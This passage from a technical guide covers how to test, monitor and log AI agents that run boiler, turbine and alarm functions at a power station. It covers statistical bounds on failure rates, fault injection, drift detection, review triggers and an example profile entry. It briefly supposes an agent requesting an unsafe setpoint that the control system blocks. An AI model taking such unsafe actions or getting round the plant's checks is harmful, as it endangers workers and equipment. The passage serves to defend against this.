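Function A's policy always gives the same output for the same readings, so running one scenario 300 times would produce the same result each time and count as only one trial. A language model's answers vary, so repeating a scenario shows how often the model fails in that scenario, but not how it handles others.

A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials:

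effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs of each scenario, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly those runs tend to agree. Thirty scenarios run ten times each make 300 runs. If ρ is 0.5, these are equivalent to only about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.5%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 30, and the bound is 10%. A test without failures gives no way to estimate ρ, so it is safest to count scenarios rather than runs.

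The scenarios also have to represent the conditions the agent will meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for how many randomly chosen cases to test, allowing for some failures. If the failure rate is expected to be around 0.5%, the formula gives about 770 cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

For function A, a random sample from the whole year would be a poor test of this entry. If one pump is out for 1% of the year, 300 random hours would include only about three with a pump out. All 300 scenarios should come from the plant state named in the entry, with loads, fuel quality and sensor faults varying as they do in operation.

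The team must also define how long a trial lasts. If each scenario covers an hour, and the boiler runs at full load on one pump for 88 hours a year, a bound of 1 in 100 allows up to 0.88 mistakes a year. If each trial were a single decision and the agent made one every minute, the same bound would allow about 53. Function A's rating would stay high in both cases, because the harm is fast and irreversible.

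### Why a new model version weakens old evidence

Operators can't apply an agent's whole record to its latest version unless they know how much has changed. According to Control Global, ENEOS's agent has run for more than four years without problems related to the model. If each day were an independent trial, the upper bound on the chance of such a problem would be about 0.2% a day. But Yokogawa installed a new version in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and plant staff have kept working on further improvements, so that bound may not hold for the latest version.

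Engineers can reuse some of the old test results by feeding the logged readings to the new version. If it acts exactly as the old one did throughout an episode, that episode's outcome still holds, provided nothing else has changed. Only the remaining episodes need new tests. Zhao and colleagues warn that this fails if a supplier changes the model without changing its name, because the logs then no longer describe the system in use.

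Running both versions on the same scenarios also makes it easier to detect a difference. Bracciale and colleagues compared two ways of connecting an agent to a network on the same six sets of starting conditions. One succeeded all six times and the other never did, a result that would occur only about 3% of the time if the two were equally good. But six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, so the comparison shows which one is better but doesn't establish that either is safe.

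### Testing for missed events

An agent that looks for faults can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. CISA says owners need to know what to expect of both. Suppose function D checks the turbine 10,000 times, catches 90% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The table shows the results for different fault rates. All the figures are assumed.

| | Fault in 1 check in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
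|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Caught | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Missed | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 180 | 198 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 83% | 31% | 4% |
| Accuracy of a tool that never raises an alarm | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The last row is a good reason to ignore overall accuracy. When faults are rare, a tool that does nothing gets almost every check right and misses every fault.

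Technicians can count false alarms because they look at the turbine and find nothing wrong, but a missed fault leaves no such record. Checking the agent's "healthy" verdicts for missed faults would be very slow, since in the rarest case only about one in 9,800 is wrong.

Inserting known faults is much quicker. Engineers might add 300 different bearing faults to recorded turbine data and count how many of them function D reports. If it misses 30, its miss rate is about 10%, with an upper bound of around 13%. Engineers can insert only faults they have thought of, so they should also check every fault that technicians later find against what the agent had reported. Grid operators face the same problem, and the panel that Khuhro describes advised validating a tool separately for each use and each part of the grid.

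The inserted faults should include silent ones, which raise no error message. Köhle, Anicic and colleagues included such faults in nine tests on a simulated factory (*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, 2026). The language-model agents diagnosed faults without instructions for handling failures, but nine tests are too few to estimate how often they would miss one.

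### Watching for drift

Drift may develop too slowly for anyone to notice on a given day. Statistical process control, which CISA suggests for monitoring a maintenance model's predictions, can help detect it. Engineers record how much a measurement normally varies, then investigate when it moves outside that range.

For function A, they could track the average daily difference between the drum level its simulator predicts and the level a separate sensor measures. Suppose this difference normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The site might investigate any day when the difference exceeds 6 mm in either direction, or any eight days in a row on the same side of zero. If fouling adds 0.2 mm a day, the average difference reaches 6 mm after 30 days, but the eight-day rule will probably trigger an investigation at least a week sooner. Chance alone would trigger it once or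 twice a year, which is a tolerable number of false alarms.

A language model needs a different check because the supplier may change it without notice. The site could give function C the same 50 alarm bursts every week and investigate any change in its rankings that is larger than the usual variation between runs.

### When to reopen an entry

| Event | Example at the site (assumed) | What to review first |
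|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces function C's language model | All test evidence |
| New tool | Function E gains write access to the permit system | Path to the process |
| New credential | Function D gets an account that can change turbine settings | Path to the process and authority limit |
| New sensor | A drum-level transmitter with a different range | Whether the trip still has its own sensors |
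| New vendor | Another company takes over turbine servicing | Remote connection and contract |
| Process change | A larger feedwater pump or a different fuel | Time to harm and the simulator |
| Drift | The predicted level moves away from the measured one | Recent data, through a replay |
| Incident or near miss | The control system blocks a setpoint from function A | The whole entry, and others that rely on the same safeguard |

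Vendor updates that add agents are easy to overlook. In July 2026, Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for Ovation, its control platform for power and water plants. They work inside the operators' existing tools, and one ranks alarms, as function C does. A site that treated the release as a routine upgrade could have a second alarm-ranking agent with no entry for it.

Near misses are easy to ignore because nothing breaks. A blocked setpoint shows that the safeguard worked, but it also shows that the agent attempted an unsafe action, which could succeed if the safeguard is out of service next time.

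### What the log must hold

An investigator has to reconstruct what the agent received, what it did and what happened next. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping complete inputs and outputs, details of the model version and its settings, and the state of each tool before, during and after use. For function A, the log would need:

- each reading as the agent received it, with the time the sensor took it;
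- the standby pump's status and the system that supplied it;
- the version of the policy and of the software around it;
- the setpoint it requested, and whether the control system accepted it;
- the valve position and drum level that followed, from a source the agent can't edit;
- any action by an operator, under that person's own account.

The clocks must agree because, after a total loss of feedwater, the drum level reaches the trip point in a minute, and a 30-second difference between clocks could make a response look like a cause. Zhao and colleagues also found that the highest harm rate they had to allow for rose by up to 2.5 times when a log recorded only that harm had occurred during a run, and not whether it came before or after the gate would have stopped the agent.

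For a language model, the log should also include any written reasoning, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. If one agent passes work to another, the log has to show who gave the original instruction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) treats such delegation as one of the main things to describe in an incident report about agents.

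The site should store the logs itself. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened at the second Polish heat plant, and a 30-day log would have been gone by then.

### How a profile fails in use

A profile can look complete and still be useless if it doesn't match the station's equipment. Suppose a sister station copies the entry for function A, which lists the low-level trip as an independent safeguard. If that station's trip shares its level sensors with the ordinary controller, one faulty sensor could defeat both. Worked examples make copying more tempting, though they also help people who have never written an entry. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's fire and disaster agency (FDMA), describes seven worked examples added to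 Japan's guidelines on AI in plant safety. A team that starts from an example should check every field against its own equipment.

Other safeguards are listed but are not yet in place or no longer work. Function E's entry might include the mechanical key system for the feedwater pumps because the owner has ordered it, while the technicians still use ordinary padlocks. At Texas City, the sight glass had been unreadable for years.

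Test evidence without a date or version number is another warning sign. "Passed simulator tests" might refer to a model that the supplier replaced two years ago. If nobody owns the entry, the engineer who fits a new sensor may assume that the software team will review the entry, while that team never hears about the sensor.

CISA recommends clear responsibilities and regular audits. An auditor could pick a few entries and ask to see each safeguard working, its latest dated test result and the name of the person responsible. This would take an afternoon and reveal all of these faults.

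### The last two fields for function A

These fields complete the entry for the lowered drum-level setpoint. All the details are assumed. The owner's name goes with the review triggers because the owner has to act on them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test evidence | Applies to: policy version 7 only.<br>Replay, 12 January 2026: a year of plant data, including 88 hours at full load on one pump. No lowered setpoint in those hours.<br>Simulator, 26 January 2026: 300 different one-hour scenarios at full load on one pump. No lowered setpoint, so the failure rate is below about 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. Version 6 failed 4 of 300 because it treated a blank pump status as "ready".<br>Real controllers, 16 February 2026: the blocking rule was correct in all eight combinations. The hourly limit stopped a series of 10 mm steps. Ordinary control took over when engineers disconnected the agent.<br>Silent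 running, 2 March to 30 August 2026: no unexplained unsafe proposal.<br>Low-level trip, 15 April 2026: passed its proof test, using its own level sensors.<br>Limited authority, 7 September to 30 November 2026: no trips or blocked requests between 495 and 505 mm. Only 20 hours were at full load on one pump, so this is weak evidence about the hazard.<br>Not tested: a drifting level sensor combined with a total loss of feedwater. |
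| Review trigger | Owner: the station's lead control engineer, by name. Next review: 1 March 2027, even if nothing changes.<br>Switch function A off and reopen the entry after: a new policy version; a change to its tools, credentials or supplier; a new level sensor or source of pump status; a change to the pumps, boiler or fuel; a blocked request; any low-level trip.<br>Switch function A off until repair: any known fault in the drum-level instruments.<br>Investigate within a day: a level error above 6 mm, or eight days in a row on the same side of zero. |
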